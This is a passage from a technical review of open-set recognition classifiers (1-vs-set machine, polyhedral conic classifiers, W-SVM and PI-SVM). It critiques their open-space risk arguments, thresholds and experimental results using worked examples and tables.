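For faces, Scheirer and colleagues trained one machine for each of the 12 known people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, using 35 images per person. They tested on 14 new images of each person, plus images of up to 82 strangers. With no strangers, the 1-vs-set machine and the linear SVM had similarly high F-measures. With strangers included, the 1-vs-set machine scored much higher, and the difference was significant at every level of openness.

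The baselines were weak. All the SVMs ran at the default settings of the LIBSVM software package. For the one-class SVM this means ν = 0.5, which allows it to leave up to half of the positive training examples outside its region. That is a poor setting for a test scored by F-measure, which penalizes missed positives heavily. The 1-vs-set machine, in contrast, took the F-measure into account when choosing its planes. No baseline was an SVM with its single threshold re-tuned for the F-measure, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the second plane. Changing the far pressure alone did change the F-measure, so the second plane had some effect. But Scheirer and colleagues explored the pressures on the 88-class test data, and they don't explain how they chose the defaults of 1.6 for the near plane and 4 for the far one.

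Using two image collections also complicates the object results. The positive test images came from the same collection as the training images, while the negatives came from ImageNet. A classifier could therefore reject some negatives because ImageNet photographs look different, regardless of the objects in them.

### Does a slab have zero open-space risk?

Scheirer and colleagues argue that the slab removes almost all of the half-space's open-space risk. They cite a result of Lévy and Pellegrino that the share of a ball occupied by a slab of fixed width approaches zero as the ball grows, and they conclude that the slab's risk is zero. The result is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from their definition of risk, which divides by the volume the classifier accepts, not the volume of the ball.

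Take two dimensions, a slab of width 1 that passes beside the centre, and a disc of radius 10 around the training data. The slab covers about 20 square units of this disc. In a disc of radius 1,000 it covers about 2,000 square units, out of 3.14 million. Its share of the large disc is therefore only 0.06%. But of the 2,000 square units that the classifier accepts, 1,980 are in open space, so the 2013 ratio is 0.99. It gets closer to 1 as the outer disc grows:

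| Outer radius | Slab's share of the disc | 2013 ratio, slab | Half-space's share of the disc | 2013 ratio, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.9 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.99 | 50% | 0.9999 |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 0.999 | 50% | 0.999999 |

In d dimensions, the ratio for a thin slab is roughly 1 − (r₁/r₂)ᵈ⁻¹, where r₁ and r₂ are the inner and outer radii. The exponent for a half-space is d, so the second plane lowers it by one. The risk falls to zero only in one dimension, where a slab is an interval. The 2019 version of the ratio, which divides by accepted volume near the data, is 1,980/20 = 99 for an outer radius of 1,000 and grows without limit as that radius increases. The slab therefore fails the minimum requirement that Boult and colleagues later set for open-set algorithms.

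The slab's width also does not affect the 2013 ratio, because halving the width halves the accepted area both near the data and far from it. The first term of the machine's risk formula penalises width, which makes sense only if the term is an estimate of the slab's share of the whole ball.

That share is still worth reducing. If distant unknown inputs were spread evenly over the large disc, the half-space would accept half of them and the slab fewer than one in a thousand. In high dimensions, the slab's advantage appears only at larger radii, because most of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. A slab of width 1 through the centre of a ball of radius 30 contains about 2% of the ball in two dimensions, but about 70% in the 3,780 dimensions of the object experiments. If the radius of the 3,780-dimensional ball is increased to 1,000, the slab contains about 2.5% of it.

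The machine cannot reject inputs that differ from the class only in directions parallel to the planes. The point at (100, −93.5) has a score of 1.25, in the middle of the dogs' range, so every slab that contains the dogs accepts it, although the nearest dog is 136 units away. Geng and Chen (2018) make the same objection in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, arguing that open-space risk remains because each class still occupies an unbounded space. Scheirer and colleagues called the machine only a first step and planned to extend it to RBF kernels.

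### Related slabs and polyhedra

*Efficient Object Detection Using Cascades of Nearest Convex Model Classifiers* (Cevikalp and Triggs, 2012) had already used slabs to find faces and pedestrians in photographs. Its detector first tests an image window against a series of slabs, each fitted closely to the positive examples and away from the negatives. After each test, it removes the direction it has just checked, so the next slab limits a new one. Windows that pass must then fall inside a hypersphere around the class, which bounds the accepted region. A final stage applies a hypersphere in a kernel's implicit space. On one set of 285 photographs with 970 faces, adding the kernel stage cut false detections from 550 to 18, while the detection rate rose from 91.2% to 92.5%.

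The 1-vs-set machine takes the direction of its planes from an SVM trained without the second plane. Other methods learn both planes together. *Best Fitting Hyperplanes for Classification* (Cevikalp, 2016) describes how to find a plane that lies close to all the positive examples and far from the negatives. One version puts every negative on the same side of the plane and has a single best solution. The other allows negatives on both sides, which suits a class surrounded by other objects, but its result depends on the starting plane.

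Cevikalp also noticed that an SVM behaves much like a plane-fitting method in high dimensions. With 7,000 dimensions, about 55% of the training points lay exactly on the two edges of the SVM's margin. This could be a problem for the 1-vs-set machine, because if nearly all the positive training examples have the same score, the slab that just fits them is extremely thin, and whether it accepts new members of the class depends mostly on the pressures.

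Fragoso, Scheirer and colleagues, in *One-Class Slab Support Vector Machine*, learn the two planes from positive examples alone. They add an upper limit ρ₂ on the score to the one-class SVM, so the classifier accepts x when ρ₁ ≤ w·Φ(x) ≤ ρ₂. They find w and both limits in one convex optimisation instead of a greedy search. They tested the method on images of the 26 capital letters, training on one letter at a time and treating the other 25 as unknown. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. With a linear kernel, the median over the letters was 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the one-class SVM. With an RBF kernel, it was 0.39, compared with 0.07. The region accepted with a linear kernel, however, is still an unbounded slab.

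A polyhedron can close off the remaining directions. Cevikalp and Triggs, in *Polyhedral Conic Classifiers for Visual Object Detection and Classification*, add a distance term to the linear score and accept x when

w·(x − c) + γ‖x − c‖₁ − b < 0.

Here c is a central point, such as the mean of the positive examples, and ‖x − c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the coordinates of x and c. If b is positive and γ is larger than the absolute value of every weight in w, the distance term eventually outgrows the linear one in every direction, so the region is bounded. For the dogs, w = 0, γ = 1 and b = 1.5 give a diamond around their mean that contains all three dogs and excludes both (100, 100) and (100, −93.5).

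A second version has a separate γ for each coordinate. Training doesn't enforce the condition on γ in either version, because Cevikalp and Triggs expect compact classes to produce compact regions anyway. They acknowledge that the condition sometimes fails in directions where the negatives do not surround the class. A third version, which they call one-class although it can use negatives, rewards larger values of γ to keep the region small.

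They compared these classifiers with the 1-vs-set machine on four classes from the 212-class test, and on handwritten digits from the USPS collection, where they trained on three digits and tested on all ten. The scores are average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, in per cent:

| Classifier | Leopard | Face | Airplane | Chandelier | USPS digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
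| Linear SVM | 63.2 | 61.5 | 12.0 | 4.8 | 61.9 |
| 1-vs-set machine | 76.5 | 60.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 | 64.5 |
| SVM with quadratic kernel | 68.7 | 63.0 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 76.4 |
| Hypersphere | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 11.3 |
| Polyhedral, one γ | 65.3 | 68.1 | 15.7 | 5.4 | 76.2 |
| Polyhedral, separate γ | 69.8 | 69.7 | 15.5 | 5.6 | 80.6 |
| Polyhedral, one-class | 76.6 | 70.0 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 82.2 |

The 1-vs-set machine clearly improves on the linear SVM only for leopards, and even there the SVM's score varied by 13 points between trials. The advantage is much smaller than the 2013 tests suggest, but the two sets of tests use different measures. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks inputs, while the F-measure depends on where the classifier sets its limits. The polyhedral classifiers do better on most of the tests. A bounded region isn't enough to explain this, because the hypersphere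 classifier's region is always bounded and it scores far below the linear SVM on every test.

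## Compact abating probability and the W-SVM

The slab of the 1-vs-set machine is unbounded because a linear score does not change along the slab's planes, however far the input moves from the data. In *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014) used scores that fall in every direction away from the training examples. They called a class-membership probability with this property a compact abating probability (CAP) model, and applied the idea in the Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM), a classifier for several known classes.

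### Open space around every training point

The 2013 calculation for a linear SVM drew one ball around all the training data and counted everything outside it as open space. The later definition follows the data more closely. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, write it as

O = S − ⋃ᵢ Bᵣ(xᵢ),

where S is a large ball containing the training examples and Bᵣ(xᵢ) is a small ball of radius r around training example xᵢ. Open space is what remains of the large ball without the small ones. Open-space risk is still the accepted volume of open space divided by all the accepted volume.

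Under the new definition, open space can lie between training examples as well as beyond them. The point (2, 2) was the centre of the circle that held the dogs and frogs, so the old calculation placed it deep inside the known data. Its nearest training examples, at (1, 1) and (3, 3), are 1.41 units away, so the point is in open space if r is 1.

Published definitions of open space differ on which training examples get a small ball. Bendale and Boult use only the positive examples, while *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes open space as far from any known training sample, so known negatives would get balls too. Suppose a salmon classifier wrongly accepts the area around its training trout. This adds to its open-space risk under the first definition, but only to its empirical risk under the second. The theorem below holds for both, because extra balls can only make open space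 smaller.

### The threshold theorem

Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, restate the 2014 definition of an abating function. A function A is abating if, for every point x, there is a positive training example x* such that

0 < A(x) ≤ Ψ(‖x − x*‖).

The function Ψ is an upper limit that depends only on distance. It must be non-negative, finite, continuous and decreasing, and the area under Ψ² must be finite. A may rise and fall between training examples as long as it stays under this limit. A CAP model is a probability of class membership that stays under such a limit. The classifier accepts x when A(x) is at least a threshold τ > 0.

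The positive region is then bounded, for the following reasons.

1. Ψ tends to zero. If it stayed above some positive level at every distance, the area under Ψ² would be infinite. So for any threshold τ there is a distance D with Ψ(D) < τ.
2. Take any accepted point x, so that A(x) ≥ τ. By the definition there is a training example x* with Ψ(‖x − x*‖) ≥ A(x) ≥ τ.
3. Since Ψ is decreasing and is already below τ at distance D, x must be closer to x* than D.
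4. Every accepted point therefore lies within D of a positive training example. There are finitely many examples, so one large ball contains the whole positive region.
5. If D is no larger than r, the positive region lies entirely inside the small balls. The classifier accepts no open space, and its open-space risk is zero.

A designer can fix the radius r and look for a threshold high enough to make the open-space risk zero, or fix the threshold and make the risk zero by choosing a large enough r. Every bounded positive region therefore has zero open-space risk for some radius, and the theorem does not determine which radius is right.

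It also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will accept anything useful. Bendale and Boult warn that at the zero-risk threshold there may be little or no generalisation to new inputs. They add that a reject option is not enough to control open-space risk, as with, for example, a linear SVM that rejects only inputs close to its boundary.

### The one-class RBF SVM as a CAP model

The one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel meets the definition. It accepts x when the weighted sum of kernel values, Σ αᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/c), is at least ρ. Since the weights add up to 1, the sum cannot exceed the largest kernel value, which comes from the nearest training example. If that example is at distance d, the sum is at most exp(−d²/c), a function that satisfies every condition on Ψ. Every accepted point therefore lies within √(c · ln(1/ρ)) of a training example. Software usually reports the sum minus ρ as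 the score. Far from the data this score tends to −ρ, which is negative, so the classifier rejects distant inputs in every direction.

Two training salmon and one feature are enough for an example. Put the salmon at 4 and 5 and let c = 1. By symmetry each has a weight of ½. Training sets ρ to the value of the sum at the two salmon, about 0.68, and the classifier accepts exactly the interval from 4 to 5. It would reject a salmon at 3.9. To accept more of the class, the designer can replace ρ with a lower threshold τ:

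| Threshold τ | Accepted interval | Open-space risk, r = 0.3 | Open-space risk, r = 1 | Open-space risk, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.61 to 5.39 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 to 6.28 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.51 to 7.49 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The positive region is bounded in every row, but its risk ranges from 0 to 0.80. With r = 0.3, no threshold gives a useful classifier with zero risk. The two balls cover 3.7 to 4.3 and 4.7 to 5.3, which leaves a gap of open space between 4.3 and 4.7. The kernel sum reaches its maximum, 0.78, in that gap, so any threshold low enough to accept an input also accepts part of the gap. Any higher threshold rejects every input, including the two training salmon.

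The radius matters even more in many dimensions, where nearly all the volume of an accepted ball lies close to its surface.

### Why the scores near the boundary are extremes

A one-class SVM does not use known negatives, so the W-SVM pairs it with a binary SVM that does. The binary SVM uses an RBF kernel to separate one known class from the rest of the training data. Its raw scores are hard to compare between classes, because a score of 0.5 may be typical for salmon on the salmon SVM but rare for cod on the cod SVM. The W-SVM converts these scores to probabilities with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample.

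The salmon SVM gives most salmon a high score and most other fish a low one. The difficult decisions are in between, where the lowest-scoring salmon and the highest-scoring other fish have similar scores. A curve fitted to all the salmon scores would mostly reflect the easy cases. Extreme value theory lets a designer model the lowest salmon scores separately, without knowing how the rest are distributed.

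The central result of extreme value theory is the Fisher–Tippett theorem, which describes the largest of n independent values drawn from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges as n grows, and the limit is not a single fixed value, then the limit is a Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull distribution. Reversing the signs gives the same result for the smallest value, with an ordinary Weibull in place of the reversed one. *The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) uses the theorem for a later classifier.

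A short calculation shows where the Weibull comes from. Suppose that no value can fall below 0 and that, close to 0, the probability of a value below x is (x/a)ᵏ. The smallest of n values exceeds x only if all n of them do, which has probability

(1 − (x/a)ᵏ)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n(x/a)ᵏ).

The right-hand side is a Weibull distribution with shape k. For 100 values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the exact probability that the smallest exceeds 0.02 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 0.133. The Weibull formula gives 0.135.

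Rudd and colleagues conclude that the minimum must follow a Weibull distribution whenever the values have a lower limit. The calculation also requires the power law to hold near that limit. If the density of values falls to zero faster than any power of the distance to the limit, the minimum follows a Gumbel distribution instead. The scores of an RBF SVM are bounded because each kernel value lies between 0 and 1. The Weibull is a reasonable choice for these scores, but the bounds alone do not prove that it is the right one.

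The theorem describes the single most extreme value of a large sample, but the W-SVM fits its curve to several of the most extreme scores in one training set. Geng and colleagues point out that extreme value theory gives no principled way to choose how many. The theorem also assumes independent draws, which an SVM's training scores are not. Training pushes the examples closest to the boundary towards scores of exactly 1 and −1, so many of the scores treated as extreme can be tied.

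Designers can use existing software for the fitting. *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library* fits Weibull distributions to the largest or smallest known values and uses them to test whether a new value is too large or too small. It also handles the sign changes and shifts, which are easy to get wrong when one fit uses the lowest scores in a set and another uses the highest.

### How the W-SVM classifies an input

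For each known class, the designer trains a one-class SVM on the class's examples and a binary SVM to separate them from the other training classes. The designer then fits two Weibull distributions to the binary SVM's training scores. Geng and colleagues describe the decision rule that uses the SVMs and the fitted distributions.

For each known class, the one-class SVM estimates the probability that the input belongs to that class. If the probability is not above a threshold δ_τ, the W-SVM rules out the class. If it rules out every known class, it rejects the input.

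The binary SVM then gives the input a score s for each remaining class. The first Weibull fit, on the positive examples closest to the boundary, converts s into a probability of inclusion in the class:

P_η = 1 − exp(−((s − m)/λ)^κ) for s above m, and 0 otherwise.

Here m is the lower limit of the fitted distribution, λ its scale and κ its shape. The second fit, a reversed Weibull on the highest-scoring negatives, gives a probability P_ψ that the input does not belong with them. The W-SVM multiplies the two probabilities for each class and finds the class with the largest product. It assigns the input to that class if the product is at least a second threshold, δ_R, and otherwise labels it "unknown".

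Suppose that both fits have scale 1 and shape 2, that the inclusion curve starts at a score of −0.5, and that the exclusion curve reaches 1 at a score of 0.5:

| Binary SVM score | Inclusion P_η | Exclusion P_ψ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

Both probabilities rise with s, and so does their product, so for any single class a threshold on the product is equivalent to a threshold on s. The Weibull fits determine where that threshold falls for each class, and they put the scores of different SVMs on a common scale for choosing between classes. Because both factors are computed from the same score, their product is not the joint probability of two independent events.

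### Two thresholds, one of them set from openness

The published value of the gate threshold δ_τ is 0.001. For the final threshold, Geng and colleagues report the recommendation

δ_R = 0.5 × openness.

The two extreme face tests of 2013 had openness of 24% and 52%, so the rule would give thresholds of 0.12 and 0.26. When there are no unknown classes, the threshold is zero and only the gate can reject an input. As openness approaches 100%, the threshold approaches 0.5. In the example above, increasing openness from 24% to 100% raises the lowest acceptable score from about −0.07 to 0.35.

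Geng and colleagues object that the openness of a problem is usually unknown, and Geng and Chen likewise say the final threshold is difficult to set without prior knowledge of the unknown classes. The rule also affects how to read test results, because a W-SVM that follows it receives information about the number of unknown classes in the test. Its competitors may not have this information, and no deployed system would.

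Geng and colleagues also object that all known classes get the same threshold, although some may be much more spread out in feature space than others. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) describes one response, the probabilistic open space SVM, which uses a validation set to tune a separate reject threshold for each known class. For their own classifier, Rudd and colleagues suggest holding out some of the training classes in turn, treating them as unknown, and choosing the threshold that best balances classifying known examples correctly against rejecting unknown ones. A designer could do the same for the W-SVM before deployment. The threshold would then suit unknown classes that resemble the held-out ones, but it could still be badly wrong for others.

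### The gate supplies the bound

As an input moves away from all the training data, the binary SVM's score approaches its bias term b, and the two Weibull probabilities approach their values at b. If b is 0 in the example above, their product approaches 0.17 in every direction.

With a final threshold of 0.26, for a test with 52% openness, the W-SVM would reject all these inputs even without a gate, and its positive region would be bounded. With a threshold of 0.12, for a test with 24% openness, the same trained SVM and Weibull fits would accept all of them, and the region would be unbounded. The probability from the Weibull fits falls as the SVM score falls, but the score of a binary SVM need not keep falling as the input moves away from the training data.

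The one-class gate removes this dependence on b and on the final threshold. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* likewise attributes the W-SVM's bounded region to its one-class models, not to extreme value theory. Jang and Kim also credit the one-class SVM with the theoretical support for managing open-space risk.

Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017) explain the bound differently in a later application of the W-SVM, *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*. They attribute it to the Weibull probabilities, which they draw as falling to zero with distance from the data. By contrast, they say that an RBF SVM with Platt calibration, which fits a logistic curve to the SVM's scores, labels unlimited space with a probability near 100%. That would be right for a linear SVM, whose score can grow without limit. But far from the data, the score of an RBF SVM settles at b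 under either calibration, so the Weibull curve alone doesn't guarantee a bound, and the logistic curve need not give distant inputs a probability near 100%.

The gate's threshold of 0.001 applies to a probability, so the method that converts the one-class score to a probability must map −ρ, the limiting score for distant inputs, to 0.001 or less. In the two-salmon example this score is −0.68, which a plain logistic function converts to 0.34, so the gate would never reject anything. The gate also needs a kernel such as the Gaussian, because with a linear kernel it would accept a whole half-space.

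### Experiments on characters, objects and network attacks

The 2014 experiments covered object detection and optical character recognition. Scheirer, Jain and Boult report that CAP models improved several algorithms, and that the W-SVM was significantly better on both tasks than the best existing methods. These tests support the W-SVM as a whole, but they do not establish that the bounded region caused the improvement, because the W-SVM also differs from a plain SVM in its calibration and in how it sets its thresholds.

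Rudd and colleagues describe the W-SVM as more accurate than the 1-vs-set machine but say it needs more computation and storage. With 100 known classes, it needs 100 one-class SVMs, 100 binary SVMs and 200 Weibull fits. Adding a class also requires retraining the existing binary SVMs, because the new examples become negatives for all of them. Bendale and Boult consider the method poorly suited to systems that must keep learning new classes.

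Cruz and colleagues applied the W-SVM to a new problem, detecting network intrusions. Their test was not independent, since Boult is an author of both papers. They used KDD Cup '99, a dataset of network connections, each described by 41 features and labeled as normal traffic or a specific type of attack. Some types of attack appear only in the test set, so no classes had to be held out to serve as unknowns.

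After removing duplicates, Cruz and colleagues had 1,074,974 training records and 77,216 test records. They cut the two largest training classes by a factor of 100 and dropped training classes with fewer than 20 examples. They then compared a W-SVM with a Platt-calibrated SVM, both with RBF kernels, and tried rejection thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of using the openness rule. Accuracy is the share of all test records that the classifier handles correctly:

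| Classifier | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Platt-calibrated SVM | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| W-SVM | 90.1% | 91.5% |

Rejection helped the W-SVM more, but only enough to match the Platt-calibrated SVM. Cruz and colleagues explain that over 95% of the test data came from known classes, so even a large gain on unknown attacks would barely affect overall accuracy. They therefore calculated accuracy separately for known and unknown classes and combined the two with different weights. The Platt-calibrated SVM was slightly better when unknown classes had no weight. The W-SVM was ahead once they had a weight of 7%, and its lead grew as the weight increased. At 7%, losing one percentage point on known classes is worthwhile only if it brings a gain of more than 13 points on unknown ones. An operator could reasonably accept that exchange if a missed new attack does far more harm than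 a false alarm.

The experiment provides little evidence about the threshold theorem, however, because Cruz and colleagues scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 across all the data. Every record therefore lies inside a 41-dimensional cube, where no two points are more than √41, or 6.4 units, apart. With their kernel setting, even two opposite corners of the cube have a kernel value of 0.017, so no test record is far enough from the training data for the kernel values to vanish. Any region that any classifier accepts inside the cube is bounded, so the W-SVM's advantage on unknown attacks must come from where it draws its boundaries within the cube. Cruz and colleagues present the work as a check on the theory and not as an assessment of a deployable system, because the data no longer resemble modern network traffic.

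## The PI-SVM

The W-SVM needs two SVMs for every known class, because one-class and binary SVMs fail in opposite ways. In *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion* (2014), Jain, Scheirer and Boult tried to use only the binary SVM. Their PI-SVM trains one binary SVM per known class and then models only the scores that SVM gives to members of the class. The probability of inclusion (PI) estimates how well an input's score fits among those scores.

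Jain and colleagues illustrate the two failures with a drawing of two known classes and some unknown inputs to their right. A one-class SVM trained on class 1 rejects the unknown inputs but also accepts most of class 2. A binary SVM with an RBF kernel separates the two classes correctly, but its region for class 1 extends right to include all the unknown inputs, because there are no negative examples there to limit it.

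Converting the binary scores to probabilities does not help if the conversion assumes that every input is either a positive or a known negative. Platt calibration makes this assumption, as does an earlier method called multi-attribute spaces, which estimates the probability that a face is female as one minus the probability that it is male. That works when there are only two possibilities. But an object that is clearly not a trout may be a boot rather than a salmon, so evidence against the known negatives is not evidence for the positive class. The PI-SVM therefore leaves the scores of the negative examples out of its probability model. The negatives still influence the result because they are used to train the SVM that produces the scores.

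### Training

Training has four steps for each known class:

1. Train a one-vs-rest SVM with an RBF kernel.
2. Score the training examples of the class and discard any score of 0 or below.
3. Sort the remaining scores and keep the lowest ones. The number to keep, called the tail size, is 1.5 times the number of positive support vectors, and at least 3.
4. Fit a Weibull distribution to these scores by maximum likelihood, which gives a location τ, a scale λ and a shape κ.

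Jain and colleagues use the lowest scores for the fit, citing Bartlett and Tewari's result that an SVM with few support vectors can give accurate probabilities only near its decision boundary. Extreme value theory supports using a Weibull curve but, as with the W-SVM, does not determine the tail size. In their trials, changing the tail from 5% to 20% of the data could change recognition accuracy by 15–20%, and some models did best with the small tail and others with the large one. Choosing the size by cross-validation gave unstable results.

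The PI-SVM sets the tail size to a multiple of the number of support vectors. Support vectors are the examples that define the boundary, so a more complicated boundary gets a longer tail. Any multiple between 1.25 and 2.5 worked well. On a dataset of letters, the share of training data that became support vectors averaged 33% and ranged from 19% to 59%, so no fixed percentage would have matched the rule for every class.

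These figures also show how far the rule departs from the theory. If a third of a class's examples are support vectors, the tail contains half the class, and if 59% are, it contains almost nine tenths. The Fisher–Tippett theorem gives little reason to expect so many of the scores to follow a Weibull distribution.

### Classifying an input

For a new input, each SVM produces a score s. The fitted curve converts s to a probability of inclusion, P_I, using the same formula as the W-SVM's inclusion curve, with the location τ as its lower limit. The PI-SVM has no exclusion curve or one-class gate. It multiplies P_I by the prior probability of the class, picks the class with the largest product, and rejects the input if that product is below a threshold δ.

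For example, a salmon SVM is trained on 20 salmon, four of which are support vectors with scores of 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1. The tail size is 6, so the fit also uses the two next-lowest scores, 1.1 and 1.2. With the location fixed at 0 to keep the arithmetic short, maximum likelihood gives a shape of about 3.6 and a scale of about 0.98. The cod SVM has more low-scoring members, and its curve has location 0, shape 2 and scale 0.6.

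A new fish scores 0.5 on the salmon SVM and 0.4 on the cod SVM. An ordinary one-vs-rest classifier would call it a salmon. The PI-SVM computes

- salmon: 1 − exp(−(0.5/0.98)^3.6) = 0.08
- cod: 1 − exp(−(0.4/0.6)²) = 0.36

The priors are equal, so they can be left out here. The PI-SVM calls the fish a cod if δ is 0.1 and rejects it if δ is 0.4. A score of 0.5 is unusually low for a salmon, while 0.4 is fairly normal for a cod near the boundary.

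As in the W-SVM, a single threshold δ gives each class its own cut-off on the SVM score. With δ = 0.1, the score must be at least 0.52 for salmon and at least 0.19 for cod.

### Why the output is an unnormalised posterior

The posterior probabilities in Chow's rule come from Bayes' theorem. Each class has a term, which is its prior probability times its density at the input. The posterior for a class is its term divided by the sum of the terms for every class that could have produced the input. If the term for salmon is 0.3, the term for cod is 0.1, and no other classes are possible, the posterior for salmon is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If pike are also possible, with a term of 0.6, the posterior for salmon drops to 0.3/1.0, or 0.3. A designer who has no training data on pike cannot calculate the pike term, and there may be many other classes with no training data.

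Jain and colleagues therefore leave out the division and call the result an unnormalised posterior. For a given input, the missing sum is the same for every class, so salmon still ranks above cod. But the sum differs between inputs, so two inputs with the same unnormalised value can have very different true posteriors. As Jain and colleagues point out, Chow's proof that thresholding the posterior is optimal therefore doesn't apply to a threshold on the unnormalised value.

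Dividing by the sum over the known classes alone would be worse. An input with an inclusion probability of 0.02 for salmon and 0.001 for cod fits neither class, but dividing by the sum of the two would turn 0.02 into 0.95. The unnormalised values can all be low at once, which lets the classifier reject an unknown input.

P_I also differs from the density in Bayes' theorem because it is a cumulative probability. It estimates the share of the class's low-scoring members that score below s. Multiplying P_I by a prior and normalising would therefore not give a true posterior, even if every class were known.

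Because P_I is cumulative, a threshold of 0.1 rejects about 10% of the class members in the tail, provided the curve fits new members as well as it fits the training examples. The salmon tail holds 6 of the 20 examples, so this is about 3% of all salmon. However, the model provides no way to predict how many unknown inputs the same threshold will accept.

### Guessing the prior of an unknown

The best threshold depends on the losses from errors and rejections and on how common the known and unknown classes are. Jain and colleagues assume equal priors for the known classes and set the threshold δ to the prior probability of an unknown input. In practice, users have to guess this probability from what they know about the application.

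For their experiments they set the threshold to half the openness of the test, as in the W-SVM rule. This is a poor estimate of the prior they describe. In the most open letter test, 15 letters are known and 11 are unknown. If all 26 are equally common, the probability of an unknown is 42%, but half the openness is 7%. For the salmon curve above, a threshold of 0.07 requires a score of 0.47, and a threshold of 0.42 requires 0.83. The higher threshold would also reject about 42% of the salmon in the tail.

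The scale of the class priors also matters for rejecting inputs, though not for choosing between known classes. Jain and colleagues say that only the priors' relative sizes count, so they could add up to 1 even when there are unknown classes. But if 15 equal priors add up to 1, each is 0.067, and no product of prior and P_I can exceed that. The threshold in the most open letter test is 0.072, so the classifier would reject every input. This threshold is usable only if it applies to P_I itself, or if every prior is set to 1.

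### Cross-class validation

Ordinary cross-validation holds out some examples of each class, trains on the rest and tests on the held-out examples. Every class in the test has therefore appeared in training. Jain and colleagues extended this to cross-class validation, which holds out complete classes too. Each round works as follows:

1. Choose t training classes at random, and choose the target classes, which the system must identify, from among them.
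2. Train a classifier for each target class, with the other training classes as negatives.
3. Choose further classes at random that were absent from training.
4. Test on new examples of the training classes together with examples of the withheld classes.

Repeating this with different random choices shows how much the result depends on which classes are unknown. The procedure also lets experimenters turn any labelled multi-class dataset into an open-set test. However, the withheld classes come from the same dataset, so a digit classifier is tested on other digits but never on letters or smudges.

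The same idea can be used for tuning. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) describes a generalisation called open-set grid search, which withholds some of the training classes while comparing parameter settings. Jain and colleagues used cross-class validation only for testing, and tuned the kernels for letters and digits with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which included no unknown classes.

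### Experiments on objects, letters and digits

The object experiment repeated the 2013 test with 88 classes, in which each classifier detects a single class. Over five repetitions, the PI-SVM's F-measure was 12% to 22% higher than the 1-vs-set machine's.

Jain and colleagues also built a one-class version, the PI-OSVM, which fits the same kind of Weibull curve to the scores of a one-class SVM. It did better than a plain one-class SVM but clearly worse than the PI-SVM. Since the PI-OSVM and PI-SVM use the same calibration, the gap between them is good evidence that the known negatives help, even when most of the test classes are unknown.

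The other experiments required the system to name the known classes as well as reject the unknown ones:

| | Letters (LETTER) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 15 | 6 |
| Unknown classes | up to 11 | up to 4 |
| Highest openness | 14% | 13% |
| Highest threshold δ | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random repetitions | 20 | 20 |

On the digits, a one-vs-rest SVM with Platt calibration was about 98% accurate when every test class had appeared in training. Its accuracy dropped sharply when classes were withheld, even with a threshold for rejection. Some of this drop occurs because a classifier that never rejects gets every unknown digit wrong. If all ten digits are equally common and four are unknown, such a classifier can be right on at most 60% of the test, and one that is 98% accurate on the known digits gets 59%. The PI-SVM kept a high F-measure at every level of openness on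 both datasets and did much better than multi-attribute spaces, the other method based on extreme value theory.

Every method that produced probabilities used half the openness as its threshold, which put some baselines at a disadvantage. The pairwise SVM from the LIBSVM package, for example, produces probabilities that add up to 1 over the known classes. With six known digits, the largest probability is always at least 1/6, so a threshold of 0.07 never rejects anything. The experiment shows that this threshold rule works with the PI-SVM's probabilities, but not how well the pairwise SVM would have done with a suitable threshold.

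### Accuracy and cost compared with the W-SVM

The PI-SVM is simpler than the W-SVM because it needs half as many SVMs and half as many Weibull fits, 100 of each for 100 known classes. Adding a class still requires retraining the existing SVMs.

*A Survey on Open Set Recognition* describes the PI-SVM as more accurate than the W-SVM, but the 2014 experiments did not include the W-SVM. Geng and colleagues later compared the two on four datasets. They also removed the advantage of knowing the openness in advance. With ten known letters, for example, they treated seven as known and three as unknown during tuning, chose the thresholds on that basis and then kept them fixed for the real test. The scores are F-measures in per cent, averaged over five random choices of known classes:

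| Dataset | W-SVM, no unknowns | PI-SVM, no unknowns | W-SVM, most open test | PI-SVM, most open test | One-class SVM alone, most open test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 95.6 | 96.9 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 73.4 |
| Digits | 98.8 | 99.2 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 78.6 |
| Objects | 86.8 | 89.3 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| Faces | 86.0 | 93.5 | 83.4 | 86.6 | 55.4 |

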